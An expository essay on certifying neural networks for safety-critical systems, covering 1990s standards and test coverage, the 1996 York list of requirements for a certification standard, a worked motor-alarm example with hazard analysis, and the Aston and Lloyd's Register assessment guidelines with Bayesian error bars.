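# Certifying neural networks for safety-critical use: the proposals of the 1990s and the assurance frameworks that followed

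## What certification demands and why trained networks do not fit it

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A product whose failure could kill someone usually needs certification before it goes into service. Certification is a formal decision by an authority, or a body it has authorised, that the product meets stated safety requirements. Certification procedures were developed for software that people write line by line. In 1996 Bedford, Morgan and Austin, three researchers at the University of York, listed what a standard would have to specify before anyone could certify a neural network for safety-critical use, and regulators have been working on versions of the same problem ever since.

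### Standards, safety cases and integrity levels

A safety standard is a published document that sets out what developers must do and what evidence they must keep. This evidence is part of assurance, the planned activities and evidence that justify confidence in a safety claim. Justifying confidence in a system's safety is often harder than making the system safe. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), written for a British study group on nuclear safety, reported that computer systems in Canadian, French and British reactors had tended to perform well in operation, but that their owners had great difficulty showing beforehand that they would.

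A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Strictly speaking, software has no safety case of its own, because it can cause harm only by acting on something else. It contributes instead to the case for the whole system, such as a reactor or an aircraft. In British nuclear practice, a good case rests on several "legs", lines of argument that use different evidence, so that a mistake in one does not invalidate the whole case. An independent assessor then examines the case.

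Developers cannot examine everything with equal care, so they also need an integrity level, which sets how rigorous development must be based on the harm a failure could cause. IEC 1508, the general industrial standard then in draft, had four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that acts on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL *N* means an average probability of failure on demand of at least 10^−(N+1) and less than 10^−N. This range runs from one failure in 100 demands to one in 10 at SIL 1, and from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

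Civil aviation set much stricter targets. Littlewood and colleagues explain that the industry aimed for no more than one accident per million flying hours, allowed system failures to cause a tenth of those, and divided that tenth among roughly a hundred critical systems, which leaves each system a catastrophic failure rate of 10^−9 per hour. The industry agreed that nobody can convincingly measure such a rate for software. So in practice a higher integrity level means more reviews, more thorough tests, and more independence between the people who build the software and the people who check it. It is uncertain whether this extra effort achieves the intended reliability, and the study group thought the effect of relaxing it "in general unpredictable".

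An analysis of the possible harm determines the integrity level, the standard prescribes activities for that level, those activities produce evidence, and an authority bases its decision on that evidence. The safety case is the argument that connects the evidence to the claim, although not every industry required one. The study group found that the draft IEC 1508 did not reflect the British safety-case approach, and that conforming to the standards of the day was not enough to prove fitness for purpose.

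### From hazard to test

In conventional software assurance, engineers ask how the plant or vehicle could harm people before considering the software. They commonly use two methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" or "late" to each part of a system. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. Suppose the analysis of a chemical reactor identifies overpressure as a hazard. The team writes a requirement that the inlet valve must close when pressure exceeds 10 bar. A designer assigns this requirement to a module, a programmer implements it as a comparison and a command, and a tester tries pressures just below and just above 10 bar.

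Engineers record each link in this chain and call the record traceability. Anyone can use it to find the code and tests for a given requirement, or the requirement behind a given line of code. A line with no requirement is suspect, as is a requirement with no test. Maintenance engineers also use the record to find what to recheck after a change, which matters because small software changes can have large effects. The study group cites a change to American telephone switches that seemed too small to need testing and took down long-distance service on the Eastern seaboard for several hours.

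The early stages of development deserve the most care. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, describes an analysis by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 control-system incidents. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44.1 per cent of them and in design and implementation in only 14.7 per cent. He infers that if the specification is wrong, testing the finished product against it will not find the problem. He acknowledges that the sample is small, but this inference hardly depends on the exact figures.

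Testers also cannot try every input. A program that reads 50 sensors, each on a 100-point scale, has 100^50 possible inputs, and testing them all at one per second would take more than 10^92 years. Testers therefore need some way to judge when they have done enough, and one is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised.

Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain the grades of coverage that aviation uses. Statement coverage means that every executable statement has run at least once. Decision coverage means that every decision has come out both true and false. The most demanding grade in use, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), also requires tests to show that each condition inside a decision affects the outcome by itself. Take the decision "A or B". Two tests, one with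 A true and B false and one with both false, make the decision come out both ways, but they would do the same if the programmer had forgotten B. A third test, with A false and B true, exposes the omission. MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* inputs, while trying every combination needs 2^n. For 36 inputs, a size that occurs in real avionics, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while trying every combination needs about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests per second.

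In this scheme, the tester derives tests from the requirements, runs them, and only then measures coverage to find code the tests did not execute. Such code indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. Writing a test from the code merely to make it run would defeat the purpose, because the expected result would then come from the code being tested.

### The rules in the mid-1990s

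Developers of aircraft software followed DO-178B, guidelines that an industry committee had published in 1992. It sorts software into levels by the consequence of failure, with level A for software whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft. Its more than 60 objectives cover planning, requirements, design, coding, integration, verification and the control of changes. Requirements-based tests must achieve statement coverage at levels A to C, decision coverage at A and B, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) only at A. A supplier could propose another means of compliance but had to show the authority that it was at least as good in that case.

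British defence had two interim standards from 1991. According to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, 00-55 governed the procurement of safety-critical software, and 00-56 governed hazard analysis and safety classification. The Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997) replaced the interim 00-55 in August of that year. According to Escher Technologies, a software vendor, this second issue specified formal methods of specification and design (mathematical notations in which one can prove properties of a program), structured design, static analysis of the code, and dynamic testing.

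Draft IEC 1508, which later became IEC 61508, went out to national committees in July 1995. It was meant as a common base from which each industry would derive its own standard. It covers a system's life from concept to decommissioning, and its software part ranks techniques against the four safety integrity levels (SILs). Structured methods are highly recommended at every level, formal methods only at SIL 4. The draft also calls for a software specification that allows the software to be traced back to the safety requirements. Brazendale names fuzzy logic and expert systems as technologies that the framework had yet to incorporate, but does not mention neural networks.

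Despite their differences, these documents all assume that a person decides what the program should do in each situation and writes that decision into the code, where another person can find it.

### What a neural network is

The inputs to a neural network are numbers, such as sensor readings or the brightness of points in an image. The set of all inputs it could receive is its input space. The network is built from units, or "neurons". Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed activation function *f* to the sum. With inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and bias *b*, the unit's output is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*). In the 1990s *f* was usually a smooth S-shaped curve such as the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0.

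Two types of network were common at the time. In a multi-layer perceptron, the outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next, and there were typically one or two "hidden" layers between input and output. In a radial basis function network, each hidden unit has a centre, a point in the input space, and responds according to how close the input is to it. The response is often the bell-shaped function exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance and σ sets the width. The output is a weighted sum of these responses. A perceptron unit may respond strongly over half the input space, but a radial unit with this bell-shaped function responds only near its centre, so the network's output approaches a constant far from every centre.

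Developers compute a network's weights from examples rather than choosing them by hand. In supervised learning, the form that matters here, each example pairs an input with the desired output. Training starts from arbitrary weights. It then repeatedly runs the examples through the network, measures the error (commonly the sum of squared differences between actual and desired outputs) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a radial basis function network, developers often fixed the centres first and then solved directly for the output weights. Either way, the result is a table of numbers with which the network reproduces the examples more or less well. The aim is generalisation, which means good performance on inputs that were not in the training data, but a network can fit its examples almost perfectly and still generalise badly.

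Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, describe the change from conventional programming to machine learning as one from deduction to induction. Training derives from data the rules of behaviour that a programmer would otherwise write, so much of the specification moves from the code to the data and the learning process.

### One test, full coverage

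A very small network is enough to show what this does to the evidence. Imagine a steering controller with two inputs, the heading error *x*₁ (positive when the vehicle points too far right) and the rate of turn *x*₂. The output *y* is a steering command, positive for right. There are two hidden units and, to keep things short, no biases. The complete program is this:

```
for each hidden unit j:
    s = 0
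    for each input i:
        s = s + w[j][i] * x[i]
    h[j] = tanh(s)
y = 0
for each hidden unit j:
    y = y + v[j] * h[j]
```

Two requirements are enough for this example. When there is no error and no turn, the command must be zero, and when the vehicle points too far right, the command must be to the left. A single test of the first requirement, with both inputs at zero, executes every line. The only decisions are the ones that end the loops, and each has a single condition that evaluates to both true and false during the run. Leaving aside the library routine for tanh, which has its own verification, the test therefore achieves statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. It also passes, since tanh(0) = 0 and so *y* = 0.

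But the controller would have passed the zero test with any weights, because the test multiplies every weight by zero. Suppose the first hidden unit has weights 1 and 0.5, the second has 0.5 and 1, and the output weights are −0.6 and −0.4. For a heading error of 0.5 and no turn, the command is −0.38, which is correctly to the left. Changing the −0.6 to +0.6 makes the command +0.18, so the controller steers further off course. In both cases, the zero test achieves 100 per cent coverage on every measure.

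A test at 0.5 instead of zero would have caught this particular error, but it would not have tested the two weights that multiply the rate of turn, which is still zero there. A test with both inputs non-zero uses all six weights, yet it yields one equation in six unknowns, which infinitely many wrong sets of weights satisfy. Because the function is smooth, a passed test gives a little evidence about inputs very close by (how close depends on the size of the weights). More tests give more evidence, but structural coverage cannot help determine how much they establish about a trained network, because it reached its maximum on the first run.

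Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, make the same observation about networks with a smooth activation function: a single test case satisfies MC/DC, because no unit contains a branch. They add that the rectified linear unit, a later activation function that outputs zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise, makes MC/DC intractable, since the possible combinations of branches grow exponentially with the number of units. That seems to overstate the difficulty, because MC/DC, as Hayhurst and colleagues define it, applies to each decision separately. A unit of this kind has one decision with one condition, which tests must make both true and false. The number of paths through the whole network does grow exponentially, but MC/DC does not require tests to cover them all. Even in networks with branches, MC/DC may well be easy to satisfy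 and provide little evidence about the weights.

The search for unintended functions does not expose the fault either. In hand-written software, an unintended function tends to sit in code that no requirements-based test reaches, so unexecuted code is worth looking for. The faulty controller has no unexecuted code, and its unintended function, steering the wrong way, runs through the same lines as the intended one.

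Traceability fails in a different way. Formally, an engineer can still draw up the traceability table and trace the eight lines of code to a requirement to evaluate the network, but they would trace equally well if the weights came from a network that reads handwriting. No single line or weight implements the requirement that matters, to steer left when pointing right, because the command at any ordinary input depends on all six numbers together. An assessor could point to the comparison with 10 bar in the reactor program, but here can point only to the whole table of weights. Retraining may change every weight at once, so an engineer cannot limit re-checking to the part that changed.

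A network's weights are data, but they cannot be checked against a source as the data in earlier certified systems could. Littlewood and colleagues credit the railway and aviation standards with treating generic software, customised by data for each application, quite well. An engineer who configures a railway interlocking takes each entry from a track plan, and a second engineer can check it against the same plan. No plan specifies that the first output weight should be −0.6. It has that value because a training run on certain examples ended there, and another run on the same examples from a different starting point could have ended with quite different weights and much the same behaviour. DO-178B allowed other means of compliance, but a supplier who wanted to use one for a neural network had to show that it was as good as the traceability and coverage it replaced, and in the mid-1990s there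 was no agreed substitute.

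## The York proposals of 1995 and 1996

The York researchers Morgan and Austin (1995) reported in *Safety critical neural networks* that engineers had no trusted techniques for using neural networks in safety-critical systems, and they attributed much of the problem to specification. They wanted a "rigid" specification, meaning one "not open to misinterpretation". Formal methods were then fashionable in research and informal methods were well established in industry, but neither had a counterpart for neural networks.

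An invented example shows what a rigid specification would have to settle. Suppose an electric motor that drives a factory pump occasionally overheats. Four sensors measure the motor's winding temperature, bearing temperature, coolant flow and electric current. Every second, a network turns the readings into a number between 0 and 1, and an alarm sounds when the number reaches 0.5. The operator must then shut the motor down before the winding reaches 155 °C, where its insulation starts to fail. The network is a multi-layer perceptron with six hidden tanh units and one output unit, which gives it 37 weights and biases.

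The requirement "Warn the operator before the motor overheats" can be misinterpreted because it does not specify how long before, or whether a winding that reaches 154 °C and then cools has overheated. "Sound the alarm at least ten minutes before the winding reaches 155 °C" makes both clear, but it may be impossible to meet when a pump jams and the winding reaches that temperature in three minutes.

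A programmer could not work out even from the better sentence which combinations of the four readings should set off the alarm. People tend to choose networks for problems like this one, where they have records of what happened but no rule. Morgan and Austin observed that formal descriptions tend to capture the solutions to such problems poorly. They concluded that existing verification methods were unlikely to succeed, because those methods compare a product with its description, and that more complete testing might be necessary instead.

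Paven (1996) came to a similar view in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, a master's thesis at Aston University. He wrote that a network has no rigorous specification of what it does, so most of the usual assessment methods no longer cover every aspect of safety. His example is a model of a marine engine. An engineer can work out the physical processes, derive equations and program them, in principle without ever touching an engine. Alternatively, the engineer can collect data from a real engine and train a network to reproduce the relationships in the data. Only the first method produces equations that someone else can check.

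Morgan and Austin also noted that a network is difficult to divide into parts. Designers of conventional systems split a complex design into components until each is simple enough to analyse. The alarm network can be one component of the factory's control system, but its six hidden units do not have separate functions that an engineer could specify and test. An engineer can instead divide the problem, for example by using one small network for overload and another for loss of coolant. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, suggest that modular networks may relate the weights more closely to meaningful descriptions of behaviour.

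### Would conformance be easy to prove?

Morgan and Austin found it "tempting to believe" that, if someone devised a rigid specification method, proving that a network conforms to its specification would be relatively easy compared with conventional software. Their reasons were that networks are simple and that suitable statistical methods were available.

The alarm gives the argument from simplicity some support. Take the rule that a hotter winding, with the other three readings unchanged, must never lower the network's output. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight from the winding temperature to hidden unit *j*, *v*ⱼ the weight from that unit to the output, and *h*ⱼ the unit's value. As the winding temperature rises, the sum that enters the output unit changes at the rate

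*v*₁*w*₁(1 − *h*₁²) + … + *v*₆*w*₆(1 − *h*₆²).

Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, every bracket is positive. If none of the six products *v*ⱼ*w*ⱼ is negative, the rate cannot be negative at any input. The output unit's S-shaped curve always rises, so the rule then holds for every input. An assessor can prove this for infinitely many inputs with six multiplications. If any product is negative, the check is inconclusive, because the other terms may or may not outweigh it, and the assessor needs a longer calculation. Ordinary training does not ensure that the products are non-negative, but developers can impose this as a constraint.

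In a later example from road vehicles, Cheng and colleagues applied their design method to a network that predicts motion on a highway. They aimed to guarantee that the network cannot suggest moving into the right-hand lane when another vehicle is on the right, a requirement that is also stated exactly in terms of inputs and outputs.

But satisfying the rule about hotter windings is not enough to make the alarm useful, since a network that always produced 0.1 would satisfy it. The factory wants ten minutes' warning, which depends on the motor as well as the network. To prove that the alarm gives this warning, an assessor would need an exact model of how the motor heats up, and engineers who had such a model might not need the network. Without one, statistical methods can still estimate from a sample of past events how often the alarm sounds in time, provided that future events resemble the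 sample.

Later writers have also doubted the simplicity. Shimanuki, Timpe and Wilson (2023), engineers at the aviation company Xwing, argue that a network's trained parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them, and that nobody can directly understand those parameters mathematically. Hessami and Sutherland (2019) go further in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, reporting that people in the field then considered it impossible to prove such systems acceptably safe. This does not quite contradict Morgan and Austin, because they assumed a specification, and acceptable safety also requires that specification to be right. Morgan and Austin's view seems correct for small networks and exactly stated properties, but most of the difficulty lay in producing the specification.

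### The 1996 list

A year later Morgan and Austin, now with Bedford, turned to what a standard would have to contain, in *Requirements for a standard certifying the use of artificial neural networks in safety critical applications* (1996). The list as given below follows Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2019), in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, who reproduced it in a table to check the objectives that their own working group had drawn up. It has 18 entries. In slightly shortened wording, a certification standard should specify:

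1. how developers obtain the high-level goals or requirements for the network;
2. what they do to ensure that the training data adequately represent the attainment of those goals;
3. which types of network they may use, and how to designate each type unambiguously;
4. how to designate the network's input-output characteristics unambiguously;
5. how developers must describe the way the performance function, the measure that training tries to improve, operates during training;
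6. what details they must provide about the network's interfaces with the rest of the system;
7. how much managers and developers must know about neural networks;
8. which development model they use for the network;
9. which outputs the network must produce in addition to its main one;
10. whether developers use formal methods or rigorous argument for the software that implements the network;
11. which methods of quality assurance apply to the trained network;
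12. that the verification and validation team uses generalisation tests to verify that the network has learned the principles implicit in the training data;
13. that this team validates the network by investigating its behaviour over the whole input space;
14. how developers check that the network does not affect the initial safety assessments of the system, and how failures in other modules would affect the system, given the network's intended operation;
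15. that developers establish the possible failure modes of the network and their consequences;
16. how a HAZOP of the network's operation proceeds;
17. the brief and form of the HAZOP committee, and the guide words it uses;
18. that developers build the network in such a way that the data necessary for FMEA and HAZOP are available.

These entries are meant for the people who write a standard, and a developer could not comply with them directly. Under entry 2, a standard needs a rule about adequate data, but the entry doesn't specify how much data is adequate. Entry 12 requires generalisation tests but doesn't set an error rate that the network must achieve. No entry contains a pass mark, and none varies with the integrity level. Two standards could therefore satisfy the whole list even if one required a single successful test of the alarm and the other required five hundred. However, any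 standard that follows the list must require generalisation tests, an investigation of the whole input space, and a network whose developers can supply the data for hazard analysis.

The 2019 table lists the entries without the reasons for them. The reasons below come from other writers and from the engineering of the alarm, and Bedford, Morgan and Austin may have had different ones.

### Goals and training data

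Because the examples serve as much of the specification, a mistake in the goals or in the choice of examples becomes a mistake in the product. That would explain why the list starts with these two subjects.

The first document for the alarm would briefly state each goal and its origin. The ten minutes might come from timing how long operators take to reach the motor and shut it down safely. A second goal might limit false alarms to one a month, because operators stop responding to an alarm that is often false. The 155 °C would come from the motor's manufacturer.

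The second document would compare the training records with the ways in which the motor can overheat. Suppose the factory has records of 40 overheating events, 31 caused by overload, seven by a worn bearing and two by blocked coolant. These records contain hardly any evidence about blocked coolant, but the developers could collect more by partly closing the coolant valve on a test motor. The University of York's later guidance for robotic and autonomous systems, *Sufficiency of training data*, calls for the same kind of comparison. It requires the training data to sufficiently cover all operating scenarios in the defined environment.

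Labels need the same attention. If the developers label a reading "alarm" only when the winding has already passed 150 °C, the network will learn to recognise a motor that is already hot, which a thermometer can do, rather than one that is about to become hot. The training error may be very small, but the examples do not represent the goal of predicting overheating.

### Type, inputs, outputs and the training measure

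The type of network matters because two types that agree on the training data can behave quite differently on other inputs. If the alarm were a radial basis function network whose constant output far from every centre lay below 0.5, it might not sound for a motor hotter than any in the records. An assessor therefore needs an unambiguous designation of the network, which for the actual alarm would give its type, the number of units in each layer, the activation functions, and the values of all 37 weights and biases.

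The inputs need documented units, ranges and scaling. Suppose the developers divided the winding temperature by 200 during training to scale it to between 0 and 1, but the engineer installing the alarm divides it by 250. A winding at 150 °C then enters the network as 0.6 instead of 0.75, and the network responds as it would at 120 °C. The alarm is dangerous even though its weights and code are unchanged. A one-page table of inputs and outputs, with a few worked readings and the expected result for each, would let the engineer catch the mistake at installation.

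The performance function determines which mistakes the training treats as important. Imagine that 20 of every 1,000 training readings come from the minutes before an overheating event, with a target output of 1, and the other 980 have a target of 0. A network that always answers 0 is right 98 per cent of the time and never sounds the alarm. With the usual sum of squared errors, training has only a weak incentive to do better. The developers could instead minimise

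*E* = Σ *c*ₖ(*y*ₖ − *t*ₖ)²,

where *y*ₖ is the output for reading *k*, *t*ₖ is the target, and *c*ₖ is 49 for a reading that precedes overheating and 1 for any other. Both groups then carry the same total weight, since 20 × 49 = 980. Whether a missed reading really is 49 times as bad as a false one is a safety decision, although it looks like a technical setting, and an assessor can question it only if the developers have written it down. The description should also cover when training stops, because a network that trains for too long may begin to fit the noise in its examples.

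The list of what the standard should specify also includes any outputs besides the main one. For the alarm, a useful extra output would be a warning that the current readings are unlike any in the training records. The warning would not improve the network's answer, but the operator would know to check the gauges.

### Interfaces, people and the order of work

The alarm's network accepts any four numbers and always produces an answer, so faults elsewhere in the system can pass through it unnoticed. Suppose the coolant sensor's cable breaks and the data link keeps repeating the last good reading. The network will keep using that reading even if the flow has since failed. The alarm's interface document would therefore cover how often each reading arrives, what the link does when a sensor stops responding, and what happens to the output between the network and the siren.

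The entry on staff probably reflects how new the technology was in industry. A manager who has only dealt with conventional software might accept a report of 99 per cent accuracy without asking whether the developers measured it on the training data. The corresponding document is a record of who worked on the alarm and what each person knew about networks. A standard would have to define the minimum knowledge required.

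A development model sets out the stages of a project and the conditions for moving from one to the next. Paven warned that every phase of the usual life cycle, from specification to maintenance, may have peculiarities when the product is a network. The order of work matters especially because of training. If the developers test the alarm, dislike the result, retrain it and test it again on the same events, they gradually fit the network to the test, and the test loses its value. A development model for the alarm could require them to reserve some events for a final test, and to log every training run with its data, settings and starting weights. Kurd and Kelly list other possible problems, including training that settles in a local minimum (a set of weights that no small change improves, though better ones exist) and training that makes a network forget earlier examples.

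### Software and quality assurance

The entry on formal methods concerns the software that implements the network. For the alarm, this is a short program that multiplies, adds and applies two fixed curves. Developers could specify the formula mathematically and prove that the program computes it, or they could argue this carefully in ordinary language. The standard would have to specify which is required. Kurd and Kelly think that formal languages might reduce the faults that developers introduce during implementation, and cite work by Dorffner, Wiklicky and Prem from 1994 on the formal specification of networks.

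A proof of this kind cannot show that the weights are good. In 1995 Morgan and Austin remarked that standard methods can achieve reliability when a network is "emulated", which presumably means run as a program on an ordinary computer. They added that suitable architectures, hardware and training techniques could give further protection at the computational level. These measures have the same limit as the proof, because they protect the calculation, while the alarm's most serious faults are likely to come from its training.

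Quality assurance for the trained network has to cover the weights. The team could train the alarm ten times from different starting weights and compare the results. If nine networks sound the alarm on a recorded event and the tenth does not, either the tenth settled in a poor local minimum or the data contain too little information about events of that kind. Someone should also check that the 37 numbers in the installed device are the 37 that passed the tests, a simple step that is easily forgotten.

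### Tests of generalisation and of the whole input space

How the developers divide the examples can decide the result of a generalisation test. The alarm takes a reading every second, and consecutive readings are almost identical. If the developers divide individual readings at random between training and testing, nearly every test reading will closely match one in the training set, and the network can pass by memorising the training readings. The developers should hold back whole events for testing instead.

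That is still not enough for the alarm. If the verification team picks ten of the 40 events at random, there is about a 56 per cent chance that it will pick neither of the two that involved blocked coolant. Suppose the network has learned that high current means trouble. It may do well in the test, because overload caused 31 of the events, but it will miss a motor that overheats at an ordinary current because its coolant has stopped. According to the list, the tests should verify that the network has learned the principles implicit in the training data. Here the data contain two principles, one about current and one about heat, and few of the events distinguish them. The team would have to choose test events by cause, and probably create some.

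Investigating the whole input space means going beyond the recorded events. If the team divides each sensor's range into 100 steps, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, combinations of readings, which a computer can test in about 28 hours at a thousand per second. The demand is therefore more feasible than it sounds for a network this small, but finer steps quickly make it impractical. If each sensor actually delivers 4,096 distinct values, there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations, which would take nearly nine years even at a million per second.

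Running the network on all those combinations is easier than judging its outputs. Nobody knows the right answer for most of them, and many describe a motor that could not exist, such as one with a winding at 190 °C, full coolant flow and no current. The team can still map the network's behaviour. With coolant flow and current fixed, the two temperatures form a grid of 10,000 points, and the team can colour the points where the alarm sounds. A motor engineer who sees an uncoloured patch where both temperatures are high can tell that something is wrong without a recorded event. The team can also check general rules, for instance that the alarm always sounds above 150 °C. When the sign check on the six products succeeds, it verifies one rule over the entire space without running the network. The 1996 entry allows all of these methods because it specifies an investigation of behaviour over the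 space and does not specify a test of every point.

### Hazard analysis of a network

The last five entries bring the network into the safety analysis of the whole system. The factory will have assessed the motor before anyone proposed a network, and that assessment may depend on things the network changes. If it relies on an operator reading the gauges every half hour, and operators stop because they now have an alarm, the assessment is no longer valid even if the network works perfectly. The analysis must also cover failures in other parts of the system. For example, the developers can take the records of the two blocked-coolant events, replace the flow readings with a normal value as if the sensor had stuck, and see whether the alarm still sounds.

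HAZOP began as a method for process plant, but engineers had already applied it to automated machines. Zhang, Bradley and Seward (1993), in *Safety Critical Systems for Robot Excavation*, used it to identify hazards in the sequence of operations of a robotic excavator. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued an interim standard for HAZOP on systems containing programmable electronics in 1996, the same year as the York list. In the software version of the method, as Kurd and Kelly describe it, guide words help a team to uncover the causes, consequences and indications of a hazard and to recommend what to do about it. A short HAZOP on the output of the alarm network might produce this:

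| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No new value arrives | The processor has stopped | The display keeps its last value and the alarm stays silent | Sound the alarm if five seconds pass without a new value |
| More | The output is too high | The current is higher than in any training record, but the motor is cool | False alarms, which operators learn to ignore | Log every false alarm and review the training data |
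| Less | The output is too low | The training data contain only two blocked-coolant events | The motor overheats without warning | Collect more data and fit a separate thermal cut-out |
| Late | The output reaches 0.5 with four minutes left | The training labels did not reflect the ten-minute goal | The operator cannot shut the motor down in time | Correct the labels and measure warning times in the tests |
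| Fluctuating | The output keeps crossing 0.5 | Sensor noise near the threshold | The siren stutters and the operator takes it for a fault | Keep the alarm on until the operator resets it |

The row for "less" shows how a network differs from a pipe. A meter can reveal low flow in a pipe because engineers know what the flow should be, but a network output of 0.2 that should have been 0.8 looks exactly like a correct 0.2. The team therefore has to recommend protection that does not depend on the network, in this case a cut-out that switches the motor off at a fixed temperature.

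The guide words need some thought, which may be why they are listed separately. "Fluctuating" was added for this example, and without it the team could easily have overlooked the stuttering siren. "Reverse" makes sense for a pipe, but here it would have to mean something like an output that falls as the motor gets hotter. Who sits on the committee matters for the same reason. An operator knows what people do when a siren stutters, a motor engineer knows how quickly a winding heats up, and probably only the network's developer knows that the training data contain two blocked-coolant events.

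FMEA, which starts from the failure of a part, is harder to apply to a network. It works as usual for the sensors and the processor. The obvious parts inside the network are the 37 weights, and an analyst can set each one to zero in turn, rerun all the recorded events and note which alarms disappear. This is a reasonable way to study memory faults, but it does not cover bad training, because every weight is then what the training procedure produced and no individual part has failed. So the analyst also needs failure modes for the network as a whole, such as failing to raise an alarm in conditions that were rare in the data. A handbook from ECSS (2024), the European body for space standards, now gives space engineers a starting point, with a taxonomy of failure modes for machine learning and an example of an FMEA table.

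Both methods depend on records that a finished network does not contain. Nobody can work out from the 37 weights how many blocked-coolant events the developers had, how they labelled them or when they stopped training. The last item on the list requires developers to build the network in a way that supplies this information. For the alarm, they would have to keep the events with their causes, the labels, the log of training runs and every version of the weights, starting before the first training run.

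## Trial assessments of two networks by Aston University and Lloyd's Register, 1996–1997

The York researchers wrote for the people who would draft a standard. Lloyd's Register, which has provided certification since 1760 and works mainly for the shipping industry, had a more immediate need. It expected customers to bring it safety-related systems containing neural networks, and its software assessors had no method for judging them. It commissioned Aston University to develop one in a project planned to last three years. In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (1997), Nabney, Paven and colleagues report the first results, which were a set of guidelines for assessors and a trial of them on two real applications. Paven left the guidelines out of his thesis because they were confidential, but included the rules of good practice behind them.

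### Scope and lifecycle

The project covered classification, in which a network assigns an input to one of a few classes, and regression, in which it predicts a number. It considered only multi-layer perceptrons and radial basis function networks. Nabney and colleagues estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control were of this kind. They left out special hardware. They also left out networks that act as the controller in a feedback loop, which need a different kind of training and raise questions of stability. Paven also excluded networks that go on learning after installation.

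An assessor had to check both that the developers had worked in a controlled way and that the finished network passed its tests, since neither was enough alone. The guidelines assumed a lifecycle of six steps:

1. problem definition, including how to measure success;
2. collection of data, and of prior knowledge such as how smooth the relationship should be;
3. preliminary analysis, which deals with missing or corrupt data and selects the features that the network will receive;
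4. model development, with simple models as benchmarks for more complex ones;
5. integration with other software;
6. operation and maintenance, with continued validation and retraining.

Collecting and preparing the data could take up to 40 per cent of the development time, and developers often had to go back to an earlier step.

### The compiler analogy

Nabney and colleagues compare the program that trains and runs the network to a compiler. Training produces the weights, much as compiling source code produces machine code. The training program is ordinary software, the same for every application and much smaller than most compilers, so an assessor can examine it by conventional methods.

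In this analogy, the data take the place of source code, so Nabney and colleagues wanted developers to control the data as strictly as any other project document. The analogy is imperfect because nothing fixes what a set of examples means for the inputs between them. With source code, one can say whether a compiler has translated a line correctly, because the definition of the programming language fixes what that line means. The weights also depend on the random start, so under the guidelines developers should record the random numbers they used. An assessor can judge the weights only statistically, which Nabney and colleagues thought might be an advantage, because safety cases usually set limits on the probability of failure.

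### What an assessor would ask

According to Paven's rules, a specification should at least describe in ordinary language what the network does, the range of each input where possible, the output values that could make the equipment unsafe, and the largest tolerable error. This error may vary over the input space, for example from 1 per cent of the predicted value above 100 °C to 5 per cent elsewhere. The developers should keep a validation set, separate from the training and final test data, for choosing among the trained networks. They should consult someone who knows the equipment before discarding an odd-looking example, because it may record a rare fault that the network needs to learn.

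Paven also quotes a rule of thumb that a perceptron sorting inputs into two classes needs at least *W*/ε training examples, where *W* is the number of weights and ε is the tolerable error rate. The motor alarm in the previous section has 37 weights and biases, so an error rate of 1 per cent would require 3,700 examples. Its sensors deliver that many readings in about an hour, but nearly all of them are alike, so the rule is far too easy to satisfy when the examples are not independent.

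Another rule concerns problems with more than one right answer. Fischer (1997), who continued the project in a second thesis with the same title as Paven's, gives the example of a robot arm with two joints. Suppose both links are one metre long and the hand must reach a point one metre along and one metre up. The shoulder can be at 0° and the elbow at 90°, or the shoulder at 90° and the elbow at −90°. If both solutions are equally common in the data, a network trained to minimise squared error learns their average, 45° and 0°. These angles straighten the arm and put the hand 1.41 metres along and 1.41 metres up. More data of the same kind would not help, so an assessor needs to know whether the developers checked for multiple solutions before training.

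### Error bars

The project's main technical proposal was that developers should attach a measure of reliability to each of the network's answers. For regression, this is an error bar, a range around the prediction in which the true value probably lies. The Bayesian method of calculating it takes into account that many different sets of weights may fit the data. Paven writes the prediction as

*p*(*y*|*D*) = ∫ *p*(*y*|*w*) *p*(*w*|*D*) d*w*,

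where *D* is the training data, *p*(*y*|*w*) is the prediction with weights *w*, and *p*(*w*|*D*) is how plausible those weights are, given the data. The integral averages the predictions over all possible weights. It seldom has an exact solution, so developers often assume that the plausible weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the trained ones. The variance of the prediction at input *x* is then approximately

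*s*²(*x*) = σ² + *g*(*x*)ᵀ*A*⁻¹*g*(*x*).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the training targets, and *g*(*x*) gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The matrix *A* contains the second derivatives of the scaled training error and measures how firmly the data determine the weights. A new measurement should fall within two standard deviations, 2*s*(*x*), of the prediction about 95 per cent of the time.

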